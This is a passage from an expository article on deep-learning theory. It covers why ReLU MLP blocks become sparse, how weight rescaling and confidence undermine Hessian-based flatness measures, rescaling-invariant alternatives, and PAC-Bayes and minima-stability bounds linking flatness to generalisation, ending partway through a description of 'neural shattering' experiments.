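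According to a summary by Peng and colleagues, MLP blocks became sparse in the language model T5, in image transformers with ReLU units and in several other architectures, and larger models were sparser. Skipping the inactive units could save about 90 per cent of the computation in the second layer of T5's MLP blocks. Li and colleagues ruled out several alternative explanations and attributed the sparsity to training itself.

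Li and colleagues explain the sparsity by the first training step. A network with one hidden layer is enough to show a simplified version of their argument. Let aₖ be the output of unit k and vₖ its outgoing weight. Under squared loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to aₖ is (f − y)vₖ, where f is the network's output and y is the target. At the start, the outgoing weights are random and independent of the data, with mean zero and variance s². The average of yvₖ is then zero, while the average of f vₖ is s²aₖ, because f contains the term vₖaₖ. The derivative is therefore positive on average for every active unit, and gradient descent lowers its output. After the first step, the weights depend on the data, so these averages no longer hold. The argument also covers only the last layer, so it does not explain why sparsity persists in deep networks after millions of steps.

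### How SAM switches units off

SAM lowers the worst nearby loss, and this pushes units towards zero at every step. For a single example with error e, the gradient of the squared loss has length |e|‖g‖. The worst nearby loss within a small radius ρ is therefore about

½e² + ρ|e|‖g‖

The derivative of ‖g‖ with respect to the pre-activation of an active unit is zₖ/‖g‖. SAM therefore pushes each active pre-activation down in proportion to its size, whether the output is too high or too low. But the ordinary gradient reverses when the error changes sign, so its effects on different examples can cancel.

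In a 2023 paper on SAM, Andriushchenko and colleagues showed that its update for two-layer ReLU networks includes a component that reduces activations. They also found that SAM produces sparser activations than ordinary training. Here, the pressure towards flatness makes units inactive. This does not show that the same pressure causes sparsity in ordinary transformers, because their training loss has no term that favours flatness.

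### Sparsity as a ratio

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, offer a more general explanation, based on an exact equality for ReLU MLP blocks. Let ℓ be the loss on one example and x the input to the block. The gradient of ℓ with respect to the incoming weights of unit k is (∂ℓ/∂aₖ)x if the unit is active and zero otherwise. The squared length of the gradient for all the incoming weights is therefore a sum over the active units of ‖x‖²(∂ℓ/∂aₖ)². A sum equals the number of terms times their average, so

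mean number of active units = (mean squared gradient of the loss for the incoming weights) / (average of ‖x‖²(∂ℓ/∂aₖ)² over active units)

Dividing both sides by the number of hidden units gives the fraction of units that are active. The denominator combines the size of the block's inputs with the size of the loss gradients at its active units.

Peng and colleagues call the numerator "augmented flatness", though a high value means that the loss is sensitive. The name comes from an identity for cross-entropy. If q is the predicted probability of the correct label, then ℓ = −ln q, and differentiating twice gives

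‖∇ℓ‖² = tr(∇²ℓ) + tr(∇²q)/q

The first term on the right, averaged over the training set, is the trace of the Hessian. The flatness is called "augmented" because of the second term.

This addition can be as important as the trace. It averages to zero if the predicted probabilities are accurate, meaning that labels given a probability of 0.9 are correct 90 per cent of the time, but this is not the case for a network that has fitted its training labels almost perfectly. In a ReLU network with two classes, the augmented flatness on an example is (1 − q)/q times the trace, where q is the probability the network gives to the example's label. The two are equal at q = 0.5, but at q = 0.999 the augmented flatness is about a thousandth of the trace. A change in the numerator can therefore reflect growing confidence instead of a change in curvature.

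In a transformer, all tokens also share the same weights, so their gradients can cancel. If two tokens give gradients of 1 and −1, the sum is zero even though units are active on both tokens. Peng and colleagues avoid this by imagining a network with a separate copy of the weights for each token, where the squared gradients add up to 2. Their numerator is the augmented flatness of this copied network, so it differs in another way from the flatness of the real one.

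### Sparser without becoming flatter

Peng and colleagues measured both parts of the ratio while training ViT-Base, an image transformer, on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Both the augmented flatness and the denominator rose during training, but the denominator rose faster. The rise in augmented flatness means that, by their own measure, the network became sharper as it became sparser.

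The earlier comparison of 50 active units with 5 shows how this can happen. The 5 units needed outgoing weights ten times as large to give the same output. For the same error, the loss gradient at each active unit is ten times as large in the sparser network, so the denominator is a hundred times as large. The numerator is only ten times as large, so the ratio falls from 50 to 5.

Late in training on ImageNet-1K, the share of active units rose again. Peng and colleagues suspect that the denominator had stopped growing fast enough because the inputs to the MLP blocks were shrinking. Layer normalisation before each block brings every token's vector to a standard length and then multiplies its entries by learned factors, so the input norm ‖x‖ falls if these factors fall.

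They changed the architecture in three ways to make the ratio smaller:

- They kept the learned factors at 1 or above, which prevents the inputs from shrinking.
- They added a separate trainable bias to each token before every MLP block, to increase gradient noise and so lower the numerator.
- They replaced ReLU with a function that is still zero for negative z but equals z + z²/2 for positive z. Its slope increases with z, which gives training a reason to reduce active pre-activations.

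They trained each model once, with these results:

| | ViT-Base on ImageNet-1K, ordinary | ViT-Base, modified | T5-Base on C4, ordinary | T5-Base, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active units in training | 10.4% | 4.6% | 30.2% | 15.3% |
| Active units in testing | 8.7% | 5.5% | 29.9% | 18.0% |
| Test accuracy or loss | 77.35% | 76.77% | 4.88 | 4.78 |

C4 is a large collection of web text, and the last row gives the loss for T5. In testing, the modifications reduced the share of active units by 37 per cent for ViT-Base and 40 per cent for T5-Base. For SwinTransformer-Base, another image transformer on ImageNet-1K, the reduction was only 28 per cent, from 5.7 to 4.1 per cent of units.

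For ViT-Base, much of the gain seems to come from the denominator. The learned factors stayed very close to their lower limit of 1, so they would probably have fallen further without it. Sparsity improved much less in a run without the limit, though that run also differed in other settings. Larger inputs can therefore make a network sparser without making it flatter. In T5, the limit made little difference, and Peng and colleagues attribute the gain to the other two changes.

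### Whether inactive units are a cause or a result

The equality holds for any weights, including random ones, because it only divides a total by an average, so it cannot show which side causes the other. Peng and colleagues argue that SGD tends to find flat minima and that this leads to sparsity, but they concede that they cannot explain theoretically why the numerator and denominator change as they do.

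Another of their experiments fits this explanation better. They gave ViT-Base activation functions with a flat section where the slope is zero but the output is not. After training on CIFAR-10, at least 70 per cent of the slopes in most of the deeper MLP blocks were zero, while at least 70 per cent of the outputs in most layers were non-zero. Training thus seems to favour zero slopes over zero outputs, as expected if it prefers flatness. A simpler possibility is that units get stuck on the flat section because, like inactive ReLU units, they receive no gradient from inputs that put them there. This could happen even if training had no preference for flatness.

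Flattening also occurs without inactive units. The two-weight example of Wang and Roberts has no ReLU, yet its curvature falls from 200 to 83. Inactive units may still account for part of the effect in larger ReLU networks, but Wang and Roberts, who tracked curvature, eigenvectors and accuracy, did not count active units. In the stuck runs of Galli and colleagues, inactivity probably causes the flatness, because switching off nearly a whole layer removes most of the output gradient. Large steps could also cause both flatness and inactivity directly.

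To separate these explanations, an experiment must change one factor and hold the others fixed. For example, it could replace ReLU with leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative pre-activations so that units never switch off completely, and check whether large steps still lead to equally flat solutions. Galli and colleagues ran preliminary experiments with leaky ReLU and other activation functions, but could not determine why gradient descent finds the flattest regions so easily.

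## Exact counterexamples: the same predictions with different flatness

Large learning rates and noisy labels can make a network flatter, but it doesn't follow that flatter networks make fewer mistakes on new data. Part of this question can be answered without experiments, because two settings of the weights that give the same output on every input have the same test error, however much their flatness differs. Dinh and colleagues showed that such pairs are easy to construct.

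### Rescaling one unit

A network with one input, one hidden unit and no biases computes f(x) = v max(wx, 0). Its only training example has input 1 and target 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The weights w = v = 1 fit this example exactly, so the Hessian of the loss is the product of the output gradient (v, w) with its own transpose. Its eigenvalues are v² + w² = 2 and 0.

Multiplying w by 10 and dividing v by 10 leaves the output the same for every input, but raises the largest eigenvalue to 10² + 0.1² = 100.01. Noise of 0.01 on each weight now gives the output a standard deviation of 0.10, up from 0.014. With a factor of α instead of 10, the largest eigenvalue is α² + 1/α², which has no upper limit.

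Dinh and colleagues prove the same for whole layers. If we multiply the first layer's weights by α and divide the second layer's by α, we divide the curvature along each first-layer weight by α² and multiply the curvature along each second-layer weight by α². A minimum with a non-zero Hessian has positive curvature along at least one weight, so we can choose α to make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and trace as large as we like.

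A flatness measure that allows a few steep directions has the same problem. In a deep network whose Hessian has rank r and whose smallest layer has m weights, rescaling can make at least r − m eigenvalues larger than any chosen value. For example, if the rank is 5,000 and the smallest layer has 1,000 weights, rescaling can make at least 4,000 directions steep.

The worst-case loss rise within a fixed radius changes too. With w = v = 1, the highest loss within a distance of 0.1 is about 0.011. With w = 0.1 and v = 10, a change of the same size can reduce w to zero, which makes the output zero and the loss 0.5. Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar problem for a version of this measure that searches for the worst perturbation only within a random subspace.

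Another definition makes all minima equally flat. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber described a flat minimum as a large connected region of weights with nearly constant error, and Dinh and colleagues measure flatness by the volume of this region. In the example, the loss is below 0.005 wherever wv lies between 0.9 and 1.1. This region is a strip that gets narrower as w grows but never closes. Its area between w = 1 and w = 10 is 0.2 × ln 10, or about 0.46, and each further tenfold increase in w adds the same amount, so the total area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues prove that the volume is infinite at every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, unless all the weights in one of the layers are zero.

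Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's calculation used a box, which cannot follow such a strip, so its volume is finite here. But rescaling can also change the box's volume. If a unit has ten inputs, a bias and one outgoing weight, doubling the incoming weights and bias and halving the outgoing weight doubles eleven sides of the box and halves one. This shortens the description by ten bits without changing the function.

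### What rescaling rules out

These examples show that a network can be sharp, as measured by the largest eigenvalue or trace of the Hessian or by the worst-case rise in loss, and still have low test error. This is because any network that predicts well has arbitrarily sharp versions that make the same predictions. The examples do not show that a flat network can predict badly.

Qiao and Wang (2025) stress in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* that rescaling cannot make a sharp network arbitrarily flat, because the largest eigenvalue reaches its minimum when the two layers are balanced. In the example, w² + v² is never less than 2wv, which is 2. If the target were 100 instead of 1, a perfect fit would need wv = 100, and the eigenvalue could not fall below 200. The curvature of the flattest version therefore depends on the function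 and the training inputs, not on how the weights are scaled, so a theory in which flatness matters is still possible. Very unbalanced versions are also probably rare in practice if training keeps neighbouring layers roughly balanced, as Ma and Ying argue.

This lower limit disappears under weight normalisation, a common method that stores a unit's weight vector as s u/‖u‖, where s is a scale and u is a vector of any length. Multiplying u by 10 leaves the weights unchanged but divides the curvature with respect to u by 100. Dinh and colleagues point out that every minimum can then be made arbitrarily flat or sharp with respect to u without changing the network's predictions. A claim about flatness is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the parameters used to measure it.

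### Confidence

Under cross-entropy, a classifier can become arbitrarily flat even in its ordinary weights, because the Hessian shrinks as the predictions become more confident. For two classes, cross-entropy is the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−yf)), where the label y is 1 or −1 and the sign of the output score f determines the predicted class. The Hessian has an extra factor of p(1 − p), where p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)). This factor falls from 0.105 at a score of 2 to about 0.000045 at a score of 10.

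Larger scores usually come with longer output gradients, but the factor p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than the gradients grow. In the one-unit network with w = 1 and an input of 1, raising v from 2 to 10 raises the squared length of the gradient from 5 to 101. The trace of the Hessian, which is p(1 − p) times this squared length, still falls from 0.525 to 0.0046.

Unlike rescaling, this changes the outputs, so it can affect the test loss even though every predicted class stays the same. Suppose that all of a classifier's scores are 2 or −2, and that it gets every training example and 90 per cent of test examples right. Multiplying the scores by five gives:

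| | Scores of ±2 | Scores of ±10 |
|---|---|---|
| Factor p(1 − p) | 0.105 | 0.000045 |
| Training loss | 0.127 | 0.000045 |
| Test error | 10% | 10% |
| Test loss | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The loss becomes flatter as a function of the scores while the test loss triples, because the classifier is now very confident in its mistakes. Qiao and Wang also prove that a network can fit arbitrary noisy labels and still be as flat as we like, so poor test error does not require sharpness either.

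A single counterexample refutes a claim about all networks, such as "every sharp minimum generalises badly" or "every flat minimum generalises well". It does not refute the claim that, among networks trained in similar ways on the same data, the flatter ones tend to have lower test error, because training may rarely produce the exceptions. Nor does it show that favouring flatness during training is useless, since doing so can also change which function the network learns. But rescaling shows that raw sharpness cannot determine test error by itself, so any correlation between the two must arise because sharpness reflects some property of the function.

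### Measures that rescaling does not change

Most repairs multiply the curvature by the size of the weights. Multiplying a layer's weights by α divides their curvature by α², so the product of the curvature and the squared weights stays the same. Petzka, Adilova and colleagues (2020), in *Feature-Robustness, Flatness and Generalization Error for Deep Neural Networks*, used a layer's largest eigenvalue times the squared length of its weights. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2021), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, replaced the eigenvalue with traces. Their measure, relative flatness, is

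κ = Σₛₜ (wₛ · wₜ) tr(Hₛₜ)

where wₛ is the vector of weights that enter unit s of the chosen layer, and Hₛₜ contains the second derivatives with respect to wₛ and wₜ. Despite the name, a high value means that the network is sharp. For the output layer of a network with one output, κ is the squared length of the outgoing weights times the trace of their Hessian. In the one-unit example it is 1 × 1 before rescaling and 0.01 × 100 afterwards, so it is 1 both times.

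Relative flatness does not change when we rescale whole layers, but it can change when we rescale single units whose activations enter the chosen layer. Suppose two such units both output 1 on the only training example and have outgoing weights of 1. Then κ = 2 × 2 = 4. If we rescale one unit to output 10 with an outgoing weight of 0.1, κ becomes 1.01 × 101, or about 102. Petzka and colleagues remove this dependence by first rescaling every unit according to how much its activation varies over the training set. (Their theorem divides by the variance, but the argument requires the standard deviation, which grows in proportion to the activation.) *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) also warns that rescaling single neurons can still change such measures.

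Other repairs avoid this problem in different ways:

- In the rescaled Hessian of Cheng and colleagues, each weight's curvature is multiplied by that weight's own square, so no rescaling of units can change the trace.
- Another approach replaces the weights with the values of paths through the network. A path's value is the product of the weights along it, which rescaling does not change. In the one-unit example, the only path has the value wv, and the curvature with respect to this value is 1 in both versions.
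- Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Networks on Toroids*, normalise the network before they measure it. They scale each hidden unit's incoming weights to length 1 and compensate in the next layer, then scale the last layer to a fixed length.
- Liang, Poggio and colleagues (2017), in *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks*, propose the Fisher-Rao norm. Its square is the average of (∇ℓ · θ)², where ℓ is the loss on one example, so it reflects how fast the loss changes when all the weights grow in proportion.

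In a ReLU network with L hidden layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by 1 + t multiplies the output by (1 + t)^(L+1). This leads to a formula that does not contain the weights:

squared Fisher-Rao norm = (L + 1)² × average of (f × ∂ℓ/∂f)²

Two networks of the same depth that compute the same function therefore have the same Fisher-Rao norm, even if no rescaling turns one into the other.

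Most of these measures still depend on the network's confidence. Under logistic loss, the Fisher-Rao norm of a network with one hidden layer falls from 0.48 to 0.0009 when the score on a correctly classified example rises from 2 to 10. Harwani (2026) notes in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* that a proxy for relative flatness also changes with confidence. Pittorino and colleagues avoid this by measuring the share of misclassified training examples instead of the loss. Scaling up the last layer cannot change that share. But the share changes only in jumps, so its derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and they have to use finite perturbations. Their normalisation also ignores biases. With this measure and normalisation, they still find that flatter minima generalise better.

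### From relative flatness to the generalisation gap

Petzka and colleagues also explain why relative flatness might be related to test error. Write φ for the vector of m activations that enters the chosen layer, the features of an input, and w for the layer's weight matrix. Since the layer computes wφ, changing the features by Aφ, for any matrix A, has the same effect as changing the weights by wA:

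w(φ + Aφ) = (w + wA)φ

Let A be a small number δ times a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. If w has a single row, wA is then a vector of length δ‖w‖ in a random direction. At a minimum, it raises the loss on average by

½δ²‖w‖² tr(H)/m = δ²κ/(2m)

apart from terms of order δ³. For several rows, the same calculation gives the products wₛ · wₜ in the definition. Relative flatness therefore measures how much the loss rises when the features of the training examples change slightly and the labels stay the same.

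To extend this to new data, we need the training data to be representative, meaning that small clouds around the training examples in feature space approximate the distribution of new examples well. The correct label must also be constant within each cloud. Finally, labels must contain no noise, and inputs with the same features must have the same label. Under these conditions, the generalisation gap is at most about δ²κ/(2m).

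The full theorem replaces exact representativeness with a smooth distribution of features, and requires the labels to be only approximately constant nearby. With n training examples and probability at least 1 − Δ, it bounds the gap by roughly

n^(−2/(4+m)) × (κ/(2m) + C₁ + C₂/√Δ)

where C₁ and C₂ depend on the distribution of the features, the shape of the clouds and the largest possible loss. As a numerical guarantee this is weak. With 100 features and 50,000 examples, the factor in front is 0.81, and lowering it to 0.5 would take about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ examples. The constants also remain when κ is zero, so even a perfectly flat solution may have a large gap. Petzka and colleagues point out that real data can be much more representative than this worst case. The more useful part of the theorem is the condition on labels, because it identifies a kind of problem on which flatness should not help.

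They tested this condition on artificial data with four clusters of points in feature space, two for each class. For each distance between the clusters, they drew 100 datasets of 500 examples. The correlation between relative flatness and the gap grew with the distance, and it disappeared when labels were not locally constant. This agrees with the theory, but the test does not isolate the condition on labels because, as they note, closer clusters also make the problem harder and a random sample less representative.

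### Why invariance is not enough

Finding a measure that rescaling does not change is easy, since any constant qualifies. The Fisher-Rao norm is close to constant. If a network fits its training data perfectly under squared loss, ∂ℓ/∂f is zero on every example, so the norm computed on that data is zero, regardless of the network's predictions on new inputs.

Petzka and colleagues compared five measures on 110 minima of LeNet5, a small convolutional network. They found the minima by training on CIFAR-10 with different starting weights, learning rates, batch sizes and training methods. Relative flatness had the strongest correlation with the generalisation gap, and the Fisher-Rao norm had the weakest. Even the ordinary trace of the Hessian correlated more strongly than the Fisher-Rao norm, although rescaling can change the trace but not the norm.

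Harwani constructs a pair of networks that fit the same training data equally well and have the same trace, but perform very differently on new data. Suppose an input consists of ten numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the target is the product of the first two. The training set contains 500 of the 1,024 possible inputs.

The memorising network has one hidden unit for each training example. Each unit's incoming weights equal its example, its bias is −9 and its outgoing weight is the example's target. The unit's pre-activation is 1 on its own example and at most −1 on any other input, so the network outputs zero on all 524 new inputs. The generalising network has four units, one for each combination of the input's first two numbers, and gives the right answer on every input.

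In both networks, exactly one unit is active on each training input, with a pre-activation of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1 or −1. The squared length of the output gradient is therefore always 1 + 11 = 12, and so is the trace. The other measures follow from the same construction:

| Measure | One unit, w = 1, v = 1 | Same unit, w = 10, v = 0.1 | Memorising network | Generalising network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
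| Trace | 2 | 100.01 | 12 | 12 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 | 0.024 | at least 1 |
| Trace with curvature times squared weight | 2 | 2 | 92 | 4 |
| Relative flatness, output layer | 1 | 1 | 500 | 4 |
| Fisher-Rao norm on the training data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The generalising network's largest eigenvalue is at least 40 times the memorising network's, so the memorising network is flatter by this measure. In the memorising network, the training examples activate different units, so their gradients are perpendicular and the curvature spreads over 500 directions. In the generalising network, about a quarter of the examples activate each unit, and their gradients partly line up.

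The two measures that include the size of the weights rank the pair correctly, but they can fail too. Suppose a network is built in the same way as the memorising network, with one unit for each of the 1,024 possible inputs and every outgoing weight set to the correct target. It is right on every input, yet its output layer has a relative flatness of 1,024, worse than the memorising network's 500. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) claims that relative flatness is necessary for generalisation, which Harwani disputes. If the claim is meant to cover all networks, it conflicts with this example.

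Reversing the sign of the 524 outgoing weights whose units are inactive on every training input makes the network wrong on every new input. The training loss is still zero, and it responds in the same way to any weight perturbation too small to activate any of those units on a training input. The weights also keep their magnitudes, so every measure in the table has the same value for this network as for the original, perfect one.

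This pair does not contradict the theorem of Petzka and colleagues, because the data are not representative in their sense. Every new input activates a unit that no training input activates, so the new input's features are far from those of all the training examples. Gradient descent could not favour one network over the other, because it never changes the weights of units that no training input activates.

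## Theorems that link flatness to test error, and where they stop

Despite the counterexamples, a theorem can connect flatness to test error if it adds assumptions about the network, the data or the loss. One group of theorems starts from tolerance to weight noise and covers networks of any depth. Another starts from the stability limit of gradient descent and reaches more specific conclusions, but covers only networks with one hidden layer.

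### From noise tolerance to a bound on test error

A PAC-Bayes bound compares two distributions over weights. We choose the prior P before seeing the training data and the distribution Q after training. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples, every Q satisfies

test error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √[(KL + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n]

Both errors are averages over networks drawn from Q. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under Q of the logarithm of the ratio of Q's density to P's. If P gives K networks equal probability and Q puts all its probability on one of them, KL is ln K, so the bit-counting argument of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber is a special case.

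To prove the bound, let Δ be the difference between test error and training error. For fixed weights, the average of exp(2nΔ²) over training sets is at most 2√n. Since P does not depend on the data, this also holds when we average over P. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average of exp(2nΔ²) over P is therefore at most 2√n/δ for the training set we have. For any quantity h, the average under Q is at most KL plus the logarithm of the average of eʰ under P. Setting h = 2nΔ² gives the bound.

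To bring in flatness, let P be Gaussian noise of variance σ² around the random starting weights, and Q the same noise around the trained weights. Let D be the distance between the two sets of weights. For a draw that adds noise u to the trained weights, the logarithm of the density ratio is D²/2σ² plus a term proportional to u, which averages to zero. So KL = D²/2σ², and the penalty, without the small logarithmic term, is

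D / (2σ√n)

With D = 50 and 50,000 examples, σ = 0.1 gives a penalty of 1.12, which makes the guarantee useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. With σ = 0.5, the penalty is 0.22. A network that keeps its training error low under stronger noise therefore has a better guarantee.

For a loss between 0 and 1, we can express this in terms of the trace. Noise raises the training loss by about ½σ²tr(H), so the bound exceeds the training loss by about

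½σ²tr(H) + D / (2σ√n)

At the best σ, this sum is proportional to the cube root of the trace, so a network with a tenth of the trace has a bound about 2.2 times as tight. The distance D matters more than the trace, because the sum grows as D^(2/3). We can choose σ after training from a list of 100 values, which adds only ln 100, or about 4.6, to KL.

Real networks, however, rarely tolerate so much noise. In a layer with 1,000 inputs, a typical starting weight is about 0.03, so noise of 0.5 would be far larger than the weight itself. Noise a tenth as large as the weights gives a penalty of 35 at D = 50.

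Dziugaite and Roy (2017) improved on this by computing the bound numerically and adjusting the noise, the weights or both to reduce it. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) write in *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds for Deep Networks via Generalizing Noise-Resilience* that this approach gives informative bounds, but that these apply to the noisy network. Dziugaite and Roy also centred the prior on the starting weights, which makes D smaller than centring it on zero would. In a network with ten layers of 1,000 units, the starting weights are already at a distance of about 100 from zero.

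### Removing the noise

A bound on the noisy network's error does not automatically apply to the trained network. A majority vote over many noisy copies has at most twice their average error, because the vote can be wrong on an input only if at least half the copies are wrong on it. But the trained network may disagree with the vote, since noise can shift the average output of a ReLU network.

Nagarajan and Kolter bound the error of the trained network without added noise. They start with conditions that the network meets on the training data, such as a minimum size for the pre-activations in each layer. If the conditions hold in the earlier layers, weight noise changes the next layer only slightly. They then prove, layer by layer, that conditions that hold on the training data also hold on most new inputs. The noisy and noiseless networks therefore make similar predictions on both, so the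 PAC-Bayes bound for the noisy network also yields a bound for the noiseless one.

Nagarajan and Kolter's bound avoids the product of spectral norms that made the earlier perturbation lemma loose. They estimate these norms at 2 or 3 per layer in practice, so the product grows at least as fast as 2 to the power of the depth. But their proof assumes that noise doesn't switch any unit on or off on any training input, and the bound grows as the smallest pre-activation (in magnitude) shrinks. If a layer has 1,000 units with independent standard normal pre-activations, the smallest magnitude over 50,000 inputs averages about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. Nagarajan and Kolter concede that their bound is large in practice. They attribute this to the conditions they chose for ReLU networks and hope better conditions will give a smaller bound. For now, the result explains how noise tolerance could carry over to new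 data, but the bound is too large to be useful.

### Curvature limits how sharply the function bends

Much more detailed results exist for a network with one input and one hidden layer. Its output is piecewise linear. Unit k creates a kink at τₖ = −bₖ/wₖ, where its pre-activation is zero, and changes the slope there by |wₖvₖ|. Rescaling the unit changes neither the kink's location nor the size of the slope change.

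Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry (2021), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, prove that if such a network fits its training data exactly under squared loss, then

λmax ≥ 1 + 2 Σₖ |wₖvₖ| g(τₖ)

where g depends on how the training inputs are spread around the bend. The first step of the proof is that the largest eigenvalue is at least the squared length of the average output gradient. The output bias contributes 1 to this squared length. Now suppose that unit k is active on a share p of the training inputs, that these inputs have mean m, and that they lie on average a distance s beyond the bend. The unit then contributes

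p²[vₖ²(m² + 1) + wₖ²s²] ≥ 2|wₖvₖ| × p²s√(m² + 1)

because a² + b² is never less than 2ab. The factor p²s√(m² + 1) has one value for a unit that is active to the right of the bend and another for one active to the left, and g is the smaller of the two.

At a stable minimum, λmax is at most 2/η, where η is the learning rate. The sum of the slope changes, each multiplied by g, is therefore at most 1/η − ½. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the table gives the largest total slope change the limit allows if all the bends are in one place:

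| Position of the bends | g | Largest slope change, η = 0.1 | Largest slope change, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 68 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 486 | 26 |
| 0.9 | 0.00017 | 55,000 | 2,900 |
| beyond 1 | 0 | no limit | no limit |

A large learning rate therefore forces the function to be nearly straight in the middle of the data, but restricts it very little near the edges. The inequality holds however the weights are scaled, so the rescaling objection does not apply to this conclusion.

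Mulayoff and colleagues tested this by fitting ten random points with 80 hidden units at 200 learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.5. In the 183 runs they kept, larger learning rates gave smoother functions, especially near the centre of the data. In further runs with moderately sized starting weights, the learning rate made no difference until it passed a threshold, because training at small learning rates already reached a flat enough minimum.

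The theorem assumes that no bend falls on a training input, but very smooth functions that fit the data tend to have their bends there. A second theorem covers such functions, with an extra term that is small if the network has few surplus units compared with the number of examples. *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (2023) extends the analysis to several input variables and shows that some functions are unstable at every positive learning rate.

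None of these results bounds the test error. They all assume that the network fits the training labels exactly, and if those labels are noisy, the network fits the noise too.

### Noisy labels with one input

In *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption of an exact fit, after first showing that flat minima cannot fit noisy labels exactly. Take 100 evenly spaced inputs between −1 and 1 whose labels are pure noise with variance 1. If the network joins neighbouring points with straight lines, its slope changes by about 97 on average at each point. The largest eigenvalue is then at least about 700, by the inequality of Mulayoff and colleagues, so gradient descent can stay at this minimum only if the learning rate is below 0.003. With 1,000 points, the network has ten times as many bends, each ten times as sharp, so the learning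 rate has to be a hundred times smaller. Qiao and colleagues prove that for n points the limit on the learning rate falls as 1/n², however wide the network is.

If the fit is not exact, the error-weighted part of the Hessian is no longer zero. They show that this part only loosens the limit on bending, by an amount that depends on the label noise and the network's error. The functions that meet this looser limit form a small enough class for training error to predict test error. In any interval strictly inside the range of the data, the generalisation gap of every stable minimum goes to zero as the number of training examples grows.

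Qiao and colleagues also bound the squared distance from the true function, under the added assumption that the training loss is below the variance of the label noise. This error falls as n^(−4/5), apart from logarithmic factors, so reducing it tenfold takes about 18 times as much data. No method can improve much on this rate for functions with limited total bending, and the error of kernel ridge regression, a standard method with fixed features, provably falls more slowly.

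The result holds for networks with any number of units, even without weight decay. It also applies at any point in training where the curvature is below the limit, even if gradient descent has not converged. Qiao and colleagues do not prove that gradient descent reaches a low enough training loss, although it did in their experiments. More flatness is not always better. When they varied the learning rate, the error was highest at the two extremes, because small learning rates let the network fit noise and large ones made the function too smooth to follow the data.

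### More inputs and rarely active units

The guarantee becomes much weaker with more inputs. Liang and colleagues study the same network with d inputs, drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 1. Unit k now switches on across a flat boundary at some distance tₖ from the centre. They prove that

Σₖ |vₖ|‖wₖ‖ g(tₖ) ≤ ½λmax − ½ + 2√(2L)

where L is the training loss. This has the same form as the result for one input, with an extra term for the remaining error. For the uniform ball, g behaves like (1 − t)^(d+2), so it falls towards zero at the edge faster when there are more inputs.

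They use this inequality to derive upper bounds on the error of stable minima, along with lower bounds that no refinement of the proof could remove. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors. The last row covers networks with small weights, such as those that weight decay favours.

| | d inputs | 5 inputs | 10 inputs | Data needed for a tenfold cut, 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on the generalisation gap | n^(−1/(2d+2)) | n^(−0.083) | n^(−0.045) | 10²² times |
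| Upper bound on squared error against the true function | n^(−(d+3)/(2d²+6d+3)) | n^(−0.096) | n^(−0.049) | 2 × 10²⁰ times |
| Lower bound on both, for d > 1 | n^(−2/(d+1)) | n^(−0.33) | n^(−0.18) | 300,000 times |
| Upper bound on the gap with small weights | n^(−1/4) | n^(−0.25) | n^(−0.25) | 10,000 times |

Stable minima generalise given enough data, but the amount needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With ten inputs, even the lower bound on their error takes about 300,000 times the data to fall tenfold, so a training set of 1,000 examples would have to grow to about 300 million. The rates prove that small weights are a better guarantee than flatness only when there are more than seven inputs. With five inputs, the lower bound for flat solutions falls faster than the upper bound for small weights, so the comparison is inconclusive.

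The lower bound describes the worst case, which for the gap is the worst stable solution on the hardest distribution of labels, and for the squared error is the hardest true function that meets the limit on bending. Gradient descent might still find a good stable solution, but something other than flatness would have to explain why.

### Why rare activation makes large weights cheap

The lower bound relies on units that are active only near the edge of the ball. Suppose a unit switches on at a distance of 0.9 from the centre and its output rises to 1 at the edge. The product |v|‖w‖ must then be 10. Ignoring constants, the unit adds about 10 × 0.1³ = 0.01 to the left side of the inequality with one input, and about 10 × 0.1¹² = 10⁻¹¹ with ten inputs.

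A ball in ten dimensions also has room for many such units. Each is active on a cap at the ball's surface, and the number of caps that fit without overlapping grows as (1 − t)^(−(d−1)/2), which is about 30,000 here. Even with all of them, the sum stays below a millionth. A flat network can therefore output 1 on some caps and −1 on others in any pattern, so the examples in one cap give no information about the other caps. Most of the data also lie near the edge. With ten inputs, 65 per cent of the points are within 0.1 of it, compared with 10 per cent with one input.

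The same effect appears in the Hessian. Suppose a unit is active on only one of 512 training inputs, that input has length 1, and the unit adds c to the output there. If the unit's incoming and outgoing weights are balanced, the output-gradient part of the Hessian has a curvature of 2√2c/512 in those weights. With a learning rate of 0.9, the stability limit is 2.2, and the curvature reaches it only when c is about 400, so the unit can memorise a noisy label while staying well below the limit.

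Liang and colleagues call this "neural shattering", because the units' boundaries cut the training set into small pieces. To look for it in practice, they trained a network with 2,048 hidden units on 512 examples with ten inputs each. The target was a linear function with a weight vector of length 1, plus noise of variance 1.

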